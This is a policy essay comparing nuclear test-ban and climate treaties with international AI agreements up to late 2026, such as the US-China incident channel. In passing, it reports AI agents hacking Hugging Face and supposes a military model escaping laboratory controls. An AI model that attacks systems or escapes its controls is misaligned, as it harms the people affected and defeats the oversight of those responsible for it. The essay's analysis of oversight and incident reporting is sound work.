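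The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have all ratified it, which gives each of them a veto. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 188 countries had signed and 179 had ratified by September 2026. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Opponents argued that rivals would cheat undetected and that the ban would make it harder to modernise American weapons.

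### Did the end of fallout remove the pressure?

Critics of the 1963 treaty argue that it solved the part of the problem that voters noticed. Parents who had worried about radioactive milk had less reason to care about underground tests, so governments could keep developing weapons without political consequences.

American concern about nuclear war fell quickly. The historian Paul Boyer cites polls in which 64 per cent of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16 per cent did in 1964. The treaty does not explain all of this decline, because the Cuban missile crisis had ended peacefully in 1962 and the Vietnam War soon took up much of the peace movement's attention.

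Events in Kazakhstan give the charge more support. In February 1989, an underground test at a Soviet site there leaked radioactive gas. A mass movement against testing formed within weeks, the Soviet Union carried out its last explosion at the site that October, and Kazakhstan's leaders closed the site in 1991. People had lived near underground tests for decades, but they protested in large numbers when radiation escaped. They were also much freer to protest in 1989 than before, so the leak was not the only cause.

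However, fear of war was enough to revive public pressure even without radioactive fallout. In the early 1980s, huge crowds in the United States and Europe demonstrated against the arms race, and the American nuclear "freeze" movement wanted to stop both the testing and the production of weapons. IPPNW also says that pressure for a complete ban continued after 1963, though we cannot tell from this how much stronger it might otherwise have been.

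Defenders of the partial ban reply that a dispute over verification had already blocked a full one. Seismic instruments of the time could not always distinguish underground tests from small earthquakes, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites inside the Soviet Union, which saw inspections as a cover for spying. In August 1962, the United States and Britain proposed two treaties, a full ban with inspections and a partial ban without them. The Soviet Union rejected both, then accepted a partial ban a year later.

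The partial ban could not have caused a failure that came before it. By early 1963, the two sides were close on the number of inspections, as Washington was asking for seven a year and Moscow had offered two or three. But they also disagreed about how inspectors would work, and any treaty needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Even for the partial ban, President Kennedy won the support of his military chiefs by promising a vigorous programme of underground tests. The Senate then approved the partial ban by 80 votes to 19. A full ban with three inspections a year would have been much harder to pass, so a deeper treaty was probably not achievable in 1963.

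Kennedy's promise let the weapons laboratories keep their staff, budgets and test sites, which gave them strong reasons to oppose the next treaty. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, put chemical companies in a position to gain from stricter limits.

The laboratories' influence became clear when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated a full ban between 1977 and 1980. The Soviet Union accepted in principle inspections on request and monitoring stations on its territory, which removed much of the old objection about verification. The heads of the American laboratories then lobbied President Carter against the ban, arguing that they needed tests to keep warheads reliable. The talks had already slowed when the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended any hope of ratification, and the Reagan administration did not resume them.

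Verification therefore explains the lack of a full ban in 1963 better than it explains the lack of one over the next thirty years. More public pressure might have overcome the laboratories' resistance in the late 1970s. In 1992 Congress did impose a pause on testing that President Bush opposed, but by then the Soviet Union had collapsed and the military case for new warheads was much weaker. The partial ban probably did little harm at the time and may have contributed to the later delay, though nobody can say by how many years.

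### The test ban in late 2026

The informal halt has so far outlasted threats to end it. In October 2025, President Trump said he had ordered tests of American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The energy secretary quickly denied any plans for nuclear explosions, and the Council on Foreign Relations reported that none had taken place by late September 2026. Only North Korea has tested nuclear weapons this century, most recently in 2017.

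*UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that Russia had also threatened to resume testing. Trump accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. The UN's disarmament chief warned that any new test could set off reciprocal tests and an arms race.

Verification is still in dispute, although the treaty's organisation now runs a worldwide network of sensors. A state might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. On 30 September 2026, the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off conventional explosives under the Nevada desert to improve its detection of small nuclear blasts (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to allegations that China is conducting such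 tests. The Trump administration has pressed China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026).

The treaty has thus funded monitoring and given governments a standard by which to accuse one another, even though it is not in force. But American restraint also has a simpler explanation, which is that a halt preserves an American advantage. The United States has conducted more than a thousand tests and China only 45. Specialists quoted by Losey (2025), in *Experts*, expected that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and could catch up with what it has already learned. The enforcement school would expect restraint to last as long as such calculations favor it. Countries with less test data have a stronger motive to cheat, so China's restraint is harder to explain this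 way.

### From the climate convention to Paris

Climate negotiators started from a weaker position, because every large economy ran on the fuels they wanted to limit. The 1992 framework convention set up annual conferences and national reports. As Bodansky and Diringer point out, it gave industrialised countries only an "aim" of returning their emissions to 1990 levels. Three years later its members agreed that this aim was inadequate and began negotiating a protocol.

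The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 looked like the sequel that supporters of framework conventions hope for, because it set binding limits that would bring industrialised countries' combined emissions about 5 per cent below their 1990 level in 2008–2012. It set no limits for developing countries, including China. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 that summer against any treaty that limited industrialised countries' emissions but not developing countries', and the United States never ratified the protocol.

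The Kyoto Protocol became shallower before it took effect. After the United States pulled out in 2001, the protocol could enter into force only if nearly all other large industrialised emitters joined. Japan, Canada and Russia used this leverage to obtain more generous credits for the carbon their forests absorb. In *Rational design in motion*, Thompson (2010) examines why the regime became so flexible. He finds that governments' uncertainty about what their cuts would cost explains the flexibility in the 1997 text fairly well, but not the later changes, which he attributes to self-interest and bargaining power. Because flexibility lowers the cost of complying with an agreement, Thompson treats it as a partial substitute for shallow terms.

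The countries that stayed in Kyoto met their limits, some by buying credits from others. This was easy in the former Soviet bloc, where emissions had collapsed along with heavy industry before anyone signed the protocol. *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2012) estimated that the commitments reduced members' domestic emissions by about 7 per cent. But members also imported more carbon-intensive goods from countries without limits, so the emissions caused by their consumption did not fall, and the protocol had much less effect on the climate than on domestic emissions.

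At Copenhagen in 2009, governments were supposed to agree on a binding successor to the Kyoto Protocol. Instead, they produced a political accord under which countries would list their own targets, and the conference did not formally adopt it. A year later, Bodansky and Diringer recommended gradual steps as the most politically promising route but warned that these might not cut emissions quickly enough.

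The Paris Agreement of 2015 turned voluntary targets into a regular procedure. Every member must submit a pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, and replace it every five years with one that goes further, a design often called a ratchet. Two years before each new round, members review their collective progress. Governments are legally required to submit pledges and report on them, but not to achieve them.

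### How projected warming has changed

When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, projections of warming by the end of the century stood at 3 to 3.5°C, according to *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), a summary by the Dutch government research agency PBL. UNEP's latest annual projections are lower, but most of the recent improvement has not lasted.

| UNEP report | Warming under current policies | Warming if governments fully meet their pledges |
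|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

The fall of about 0.3°C in projected warming between UNEP's 2024 and 2025 reports overstates what governments had done. Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* attributes a third of the fall to a change in UNEP's method. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) predicted that the American withdrawal from Paris in January 2026 would cancel another 0.1°C, which leaves an improvement of only about 0.1°C.

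Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports projected warming of 2.6°C if countries deliver their pledges and 2.8°C under current policies. Joeri Rogelj, a climate scientist who worked on the UNEP report, blames the worse outlook mainly on the reversal of American climate policies. Rogelj (2026) also warns against reading the smaller "emissions gap" as progress. The gap is the difference between pledged emissions in 2035 and the level needed for a temperature goal. It shrank because UNEP dropped scenarios that are no longer possible and compared the pledges with a less demanding one, in which warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C before returning to 1.5°C.

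The new pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035. That easier scenario requires a cut of 45 per cent, according to *UNEP* (2026), a Carbon Brief article on the findings. Even keeping warming below 2°C would take a cut of about 24 per cent.

Actual emissions give a slightly better picture. They grew by 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8 per cent a year afterwards. At the earlier rate they would have reached about 64 billion tonnes in 2025, compared with the 58.4 billion that UNEP estimates. If the earlier trend would otherwise have continued, the difference of more than 5 billion tonnes is a rough upper limit on what Paris could have achieved. But China's growth was already slowing, and the period includes the pandemic.

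### Pledges or cheaper technology?

Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries became much cheaper over the same years. Solar and wind power have repeatedly outpaced the most optimistic forecasts since 2015, according to UNEP's summary, reposted as Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Some of the cuts that governments pledged may therefore have happened without the pledges.

Almost every country joined the Paris Agreement, so researchers can hardly identify its effect in the usual way, by comparing members with outsiders. They can instead run an energy model with different combinations of costs and policies. Suppose a model projects 3.5°C of warming with the costs and policies of 2015, and 2.8°C with those of today. With today's costs but the old policies it projects 3.1°C, and with today's policies but the old costs, 3.3°C. Policies then account for 0.3°C of the 0.7°C improvement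 if the researchers change costs first, but only 0.2°C if they change policies first. The answers differ because a rule that favours clean power achieves more when clean power is cheap.

Another approach is to look for sudden changes in emissions and match them to policies. *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (Stechemesser and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,500 policies in 41 countries from 1998 to 2022. It compared each country's emissions with those of others and found 63 large falls that coincided with new policies. Some climate policies evidently work, but this method does not show whether the Paris Agreement led governments to adopt them.

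Costs also depend on earlier policies. The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly a fifth each time total production has doubled, so any government that subsidises solar power helps make it cheaper for everyone. Germany began guaranteeing generous prices for solar electricity in 2000, and China built the factories to meet the demand. This was well under way before the Paris Agreement. China now supplies 83 per cent of global renewable energy equipment and installs more than half of the world's wind and solar power, according to the Energy Transitions Commission, a group of energy and industrial companies. Even without a climate treaty, China would have had reasons to do this, because it wanted to lead a growing industry and import less fuel.

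The American withdrawal from Paris is a small test of how much national pledges matter. The same group says federal policy has kept the country's shift to clean energy from accelerating but has not stopped it entirely. If that continues, costs and state policies must be causing much of the progress that supporters of Paris attribute to national pledges. But the United States left less than a year ago, and many of the projects now under construction began before that.

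These methods support a fairly confident claim that policies and cheaper technology both reduced emissions, but the effect of the pledges themselves remains very uncertain. The Paris Agreement may have contributed to the technology's success if it led investors to expect that demand would keep growing.

### Is Paris a working ratchet?

Supporters can argue that Paris needs only to turn cheaper technology into stronger commitments, not to cause the technological change itself. Its five-year deadline forces every government to reconsider what it can afford, which no previous climate agreement did for both rich and poor countries. Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* reports that UNEP credits Paris with a key role in lowering projected warming and in encouraging renewable energy and climate policies. On this view, the fall in projected warming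 from 3–3.5°C is what a ratchet should produce, and the setback in 2026 came from one government's decision to leave.

The weakness of this argument is that most pledges have not tightened as clean energy has become cheaper. According to Rogelj, countries on course to meet their targets typically set targets much weaker than the emissions cuts that current trends would produce. Such pledges require no extra cuts, so they have no depth. Many other countries will miss their targets without new policies. Only 13 countries, with less than 1 per cent of global emissions, had strengthened their 2030 targets by the time of the 2025 report. NewClimate Institute's *Little change in warming outlook now for four years* describes a nearly constant warming outlook over a period when renewable power grew fast enough to overtake coal.

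UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, has made much the same criticism. In Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*, she says that countries have had three attempts to deliver on Paris and that "each time they have landed off target". The rule that each pledge must exceed the last may encourage governments to start low, as it did with players in Gallier and colleagues' experiment. The rule also does not bind a government that leaves the agreement.

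The evidence against the Paris Agreement working as a ratchet is stronger than the evidence for it. Governments have kept negotiating, which is an achievement, but in recent years the talks have produced little extra ambition. Projections did fall early on, but this is at least as consistent with outside changes deepening cooperation as with the agreement doing so.

### Could governments have started with more?

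When the United States refused specific targets in the 1992 climate convention, the European governments that wanted them could have gone ahead on their own. The European Commission proposed a tax on energy and carbon that year, but made it conditional on similar action by other rich countries, and member governments never adopted it. Even the governments that most wanted targets were evidently unwilling to pay much unless their competitors did too.

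The Kyoto Protocol is the best evidence on what a deeper treaty would have achieved. It set binding limits, but the United States, then the largest emitter, stayed out, and emissions in developing countries grew quickly. In 2015, the American government needed an agreement it could join without a Senate vote, so on the last day of the Paris talks its negotiators insisted on changing "shall" to "should" in the sentence about rich countries' targets. China and India did not want binding targets either. Governments could not have agreed on a universal treaty with enforceable limits in 2015, just as they could not have agreed on a full test ban in 1963.

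A smaller group of countries might have been able to reach an agreement with trade penalties, like the Montreal Protocol. The European Union has moved in that direction, and since January 2026 its rules have put a carbon price on imports of steel, cement and some other goods. The Paris Agreement did not prevent this, but it may have delayed it, because governments that had just agreed to let each country choose its own effort were reluctant to start punishing one another. If so, the countries most willing to act spent several years waiting for the rest.

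## International AI agreements up to December 2026

Governments agreed on general principles for AI in 2019, but their first major joint statement on the dangers of the most advanced systems came in November 2023, when 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. Many more statements have followed, but hardly any contain a limit specific enough for an outsider to tell whether a government has kept it. The most important statements are between the United States and China, whose companies make the most powerful models.

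### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2023, the month of the Bletchley meeting, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold formal talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. It considers the most significant to be a November 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

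The statement had no depth for the United States, because its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already promised to keep a human involved in every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. China had made no similar promise in public, and American officials had been asking for one since at least May 2024, so the statement was a diplomatic gain for Washington. But China's leaders keep such tight control of their nuclear forces that they probably never meant to let a machine make that decision.

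The statement also left out most of the ways AI could affect a nuclear crisis. A country could still use AI to judge whether a radar signal is an incoming missile, then show the result to a president who has ten minutes to respond. Neither side can easily check the other's compliance, because a launch system that needs a human decision may look the same from outside as one that does not.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

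The official talks between the United States and China then stopped. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without any. They agreed to resume talks when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

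The next session was in New York that September, around a meeting between the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called it the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations. Diplomats and national security officials had led the 2024 talks, under a different American president, so different government offices started the new dialogue.

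After Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, each government published its own account of what they had agreed. The Chinese account, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), contains three sentences on AI. The governments will hold an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November 2026, and will set up a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House announced the same two steps but called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese account does not use the term "super intelligence", although the White House announced that the leaders had agreed to use it, according to *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026).

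The channel could have some depth, because a government that used it might have to admit an embarrassing failure to a rival. Its depth depends on what counts as an incident, which neither government has explained. Bessent had proposed a system for incidents that could threaten national security, whereas the Chinese list refers simply to AI incidents. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not indicate who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

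In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If the proposed US-China alert channel had existed and covered all serious AI incidents, the United States would presumably have had to warn China. If it had covered only threats to national security, American officials could have argued that an attack on a private company did not qualify. They would also have depended on OpenAI to tell them about the attack. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) includes an interview with Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, who says the plan lacks a role for private companies.

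Governments would send some alerts even without an agreement. If an American model accidentally attacked a Chinese power grid, the US government would have good reason to say quickly that it had not ordered the attack. It would be much less willing to report that a secret military model had escaped its controls in a laboratory. The channel has depth only if it leads governments to report incidents like the laboratory escape.

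Downs counts notice of nuclear accidents as a coordination problem. Getting governments to report AI incidents is harder, because an AI incident may leave no trace outside the company where it happened, and a government that kept quiet might never be caught. Radiation from Chernobyl, by contrast, set off alarms at a Swedish power station in 1986 before the Soviet government had admitted the accident, so the accident could not be kept secret.

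The two countries also have a poor record with direct lines. In two past incidents the lines worked, but one side did not want to talk. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade by mistake. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

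Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the modest channel has an advantage, because the two sides don't need to trust each other first, only to recognise that they share some weaknesses. He suggests adding named contacts, a scale for classifying incidents and emergency procedures. These would be fairly easy to agree on and would make the channel more useful, so whether the governments add them is a good early test of how serious they are. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* warns that such measures require agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise a response. It argues that without these agencies, support from the two leaders will produce "a channel rather than a process".

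### The Shenzhen understanding

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He linked this to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. Public reports do not make clear whether the dialogue round planned for November took place separately from that meeting, or whether the two sides exchanged any testing methods.

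Three accounts of what the leaders agreed in Shenzhen differ. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what those would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to work together on AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but does not mention military decisions. The understanding that humans should be involved in military AI decisions comes from Bessent's CNBC interview the next day, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

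Bessent described the understanding in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no major military operation should begin without a human. The first version would forbid the automatic mode of the Phalanx gun, which American warships have carried since the 1980s. In that mode, the gun can detect an incoming missile and fire at it without a human decision, because a sailor would be too slow. The first version would therefore be deep and probably unacceptable to both navies. The second would allow the automatic mode, along with drones that choose their own targets once a commander has approved the operation.

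The second version is more plausible and has little depth. Generals and political leaders want to decide for themselves when to start a major operation, and neither government has shown any wish to give up that decision. Compliance would be as hard to check as with nuclear weapons. A shipping inspector could see whether an oil tanker had separate ballast tanks, but a military can change how much its software does without a human by installing an update. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work.

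The two governments have kept their rivalry over AI out of these talks, and so far neither has given up anything it wanted to do. The United States further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent told CNBC that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in September, hours before his summit with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed.

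### Declarations among wider groups

The United States, China and the other signatories of the Bletchley Declaration recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and agreed to keep meeting, but the declaration did not limit any kind of AI. Participants at the Bletchley summit also supported a joint scientific report on the risks, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, went further. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below them. In a separate statement, 27 countries and the European Union said they would work on shared thresholds for severe risks before the following summit in Paris. Framework conventions rely on planned follow-ups like this, but the Paris summit of February 2025 set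 no thresholds, and the United States and Britain refused to sign even its general declaration. A year later in New Delhi, the United States joined dozens of other countries in a declaration that relied on voluntary cooperation.

The closest thing to a framework convention is a Council of Europe treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024. Unlike the summit declarations, it binds the states that ratify it. They must report to a conference of the parties on what they have done, much as under the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. But the treaty does not cover national defence, and it lets governments exempt activities that protect national security and choose how to deal with private companies. It probably requires little new from members of the European Union, whose own AI law is stricter and more detailed.

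On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The countries included France and Canada, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

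The promise of testing has little depth for the leading companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed in August 2024 to let the US government's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. A company can also decide for itself when testing is appropriate. The promise to share alerts could matter more, for the same reasons as the channel between Washington and Beijing, but it has the same weakness, since others are unlikely to find out if a company breaks the promise by hiding an incident.

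Twelve days later, governments in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human decisions. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to produce a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. Governments had been discussing these weapons for 13 years. The UN's secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by 2026, but the United States proposed five years of work towards a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

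The Geneva talks belong to a 1980 convention on conventional weapons, which regulates particular weapons through separate protocols. In 1995 its members banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them widely. But a year later they adopted a protocol on landmines so weak that dissatisfied governments went elsewhere to negotiate the 1997 ban. Members decide by consensus, so the United States or Russia could again force others to choose between a weak text and a separate treaty.

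China and the United States also disagree about where global rules should come from. In July 2026 China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. China wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes progress at the UN's forum on AI in the same period. But a forum that the United States distrusts will struggle to impose duties on American companies.

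### How deep each step is

The table compares the main steps. None of them includes a penalty for a breach. Parties to the Council of Europe treaty can question one another's reports. Under the others, a government or company that broke a commitment would risk only its reputation.

| Step | What it asks for | Would the parties have done it anyway? | How could others check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | More meetings and research on risks | Much of it, though perhaps not a joint scientific report | Meetings and reports are public |
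| Council of Europe treaty, 2024 | Protection of rights when public bodies use AI | Mostly, for members of the European Union | National reports |
| US–China nuclear statement, 2024 | Human control of nuclear weapons use | The United States would, and China probably would | Hardly at all |
| US–China dialogue and channel, September 2026 | Talks and alerts about incidents | They would send some alerts anyway, but not the most embarrassing | Only by discovering an incident that the other side hid |
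| Paris Call, 2026 | Some outside testing and shared alerts | The leading companies already allowed some testing | Partly, if testers publish their results |
| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | A human decision before major military action | Probably | Hardly at all |
| Geneva decision, 2026 | A draft text on autonomous weapons within two years | Probably not, but nobody has to change any weapons yet | By seeing whether a text appears |

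The later steps cover more subjects than the earlier ones, but there is little sign that they are deeper. The 2026 Shenzhen understanding extends human control from nuclear weapons to all major military action. However, its details come from a television interview, whereas the 2024 statement appeared in an official White House account of the presidents' meeting. A government could therefore easily deny later that it had accepted the Shenzhen understanding.

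Companies' promises have become weaker in one important respect. At Seoul, companies agreed to set limits beyond which they would stop. The Paris Call contains no common limits, and two of the largest companies that had signed in Seoul did not join. The Geneva decision moves the process from discussion to drafting, which makes the regime deeper in the legal sense described by Bodansky and Diringer. The decision will have no effect on behaviour unless the text contains requirements and governments accept them.

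The incident channel is the best candidate for deepening, because it could lead governments to reveal things they would rather hide. But its depth depends on how they use it, and there is no public record of an alert so far.

### Did earlier steps lead to later ones?

The November 2023 agreement to hold talks led directly to the Geneva meeting in May 2024. That meeting may have helped produce the nuclear statement six months later by giving officials a chance to explain what they wanted, but the United States was already asking China for such a promise through other routes. In July 2024, China had suspended separate nuclear arms control talks to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. Xi accepted the statement anyway, perhaps because it required so little of China.

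These steps are harder to link to those of 2026. The dialogue lapsed after the change of president, and the governments later set up another one under different officials. If the first talks had built trust or useful institutions, we would expect some of the work to have continued. The earlier talks may still have given both sides some experience, but no public evidence shows that the negotiators of 2026 drew on it.

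The steps within 2026 are more clearly connected. The leaders agreed in May to hold a dialogue, their officials met in September, and Bessent proposed the incident channel after that meeting. This sequence fits the view that governments were carrying out a plan, though the AI incidents of that summer may also have influenced them. The July attack on Hugging Face cannot explain the dialogue, which had already been agreed, but the channel was proposed after the attack, when calls for safety measures had become more urgent. To separate the influence of the plan from that of the incidents, a historian would need to know whether officials had already discussed an alert system in May.

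George Chen, a political risk adviser, made remarks to Lim and Kok that may encourage supporters of gradual steps. He expects substance only once the two sides trust each other, and suggested that they could take up harder issues later, including AI weapons and distillation, in which a company trains a model on a rival's outputs. The United States accused six Chinese firms of distillation less than two weeks before the September session, but the talks still went ahead. This shows that the dialogue can survive a dispute of this kind, but not that it can resolve one.

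In the wider group, one lasting result of the Bletchley meeting was a joint report led by Bengio, who later became co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI. The report probably gave governments a model for that panel, although they had other examples, such as the long-running scientific panel on climate change. Shared research is the most likely benefit of a shallow agreement, but it has not yet led governments to agree on any thresholds.

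### How little three years can show

Few regimes that began without limits have adopted them within three years. The ozone regime did, but its members were already negotiating controls when it began. The first sulphur limits came almost six years after the acid rain convention, and the Kyoto Protocol came five years after the climate convention. An AI regime that was going to deepen could therefore look much like the present one.

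If AI agreements had a 50 per cent chance in 2023 of eventually deepening, and a quarter of regimes that deepen do so within three years, then three years without deepening would lower that chance to about 43 per cent. The lack of deepening so far would therefore be only weak evidence that the agreements never will deepen.

Most of the US–China record is even shorter. In early December 2026, the incident channel was ten weeks old and the Shenzhen understanding just over two weeks old. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Researchers also have almost nothing to compare these agreements with, because the United States and China are the only leading AI powers and both take part. Secrecy makes it hard to estimate what either country would have done without the agreements, particularly with its armed forces.

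The number of further declarations will be weak evidence of whether cooperation is deepening. Stronger evidence would be a published definition of an AI incident, a Geneva text that would force armies to change weapons they already have, or an alert from one side about a failure the other could not have discovered itself. Governments might well keep such an alert secret, so the channel could work for years before outsiders had proof.

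## Whether modest AI red lines could deepen

Governments have accepted almost no specific limits on AI, so campaigners and researchers have proposed their own. Some would start with a few prohibitions that nearly every government could accept, or with regular talks. Others have drafted treaties that would stop the most dangerous development.

### Proposals that begin modestly

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* says that red lines "represent the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". It called for an agreement with robust enforcement by the end of 2026, but the steps it suggested would take longer. A few willing countries would promote the idea, and governments would "endorse initial red lines" at the New Delhi summit in February. By the end of the year, either a UN resolution would invite talks on a binding treaty or a group of willing ministers would launch them. The New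 Delhi declaration relied on voluntary cooperation instead, and less than four weeks of the year remain.

The campaign does not endorse any particular red line, and its examples differ greatly in depth. One would forbid governments from letting AI launch nuclear weapons. The organisers point out that the United States and China have already agreed on this. Another would ban systems that can significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, which could force leading companies to change how they do research.

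The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, described his first step in two ways at a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026. *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (Express Tribune, 2026) quotes him asking governments to "develop within the next year" a global framework with independent oversight. He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. But according to *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (allAfrica, 2026), he told reporters that the summit was calling on governments to "begin discussions" on such a framework, which they could do within a year without accepting any limits.

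Guterres does not think voluntary restraint is enough. In September he warned that isolated and unverifiable pauses in AI development would not solve the problem, and said "we need more than good intentions", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will decide whether to pursue the framework.

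Several analysts of US–China relations would start with regular talks. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue for them in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing dialogue with a narrow scope, modelled on the two countries' military talks about safety at sea, so that officials have channels "before they are needed in a crisis". In Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, the former US national security adviser Jake Sullivan argues for direct dialogue between the governments "even if it is quite modest at first".

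These are mainly arguments for talking, but some analysts also predict what will follow. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* proposes a working group that begins with "low-cost information sharing" and then "ratchets up into genuine technical and political cooperation". The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests discussing how to test models for extreme risks "as a starting point".

Some opponents of limits also think talks could deepen, and they see this as a danger. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, subtitled "Talk, But Don't Sign Anything", supports discussions but warns that they could "drift toward enforceable limits on AI". It notes that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention also began with talks. If American officials share this fear, they have a reason to keep the first agreement vague, or to fight over terms that look harmless. The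 prospect of strict limits later may therefore make a modest first agreement harder to reach.

### Proposals for strict treaties

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers fear that AI much more capable than people would cause human extinction. The treaty would ban any training run that takes more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP), about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, released in January 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring.

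The treaty would also require anyone whose chips have more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s to keep them in a monitored facility. It would restrict some research too, because better methods can make AI more capable without more chips.

Scher and colleagues argue that "we need to stop before dangerous AI systems have been trained", because governments would otherwise have to control how people used those systems as well as how companies trained new ones. But they accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and describe how governments could reach the treaty in stages, taking "more substantial steps as political will increases".

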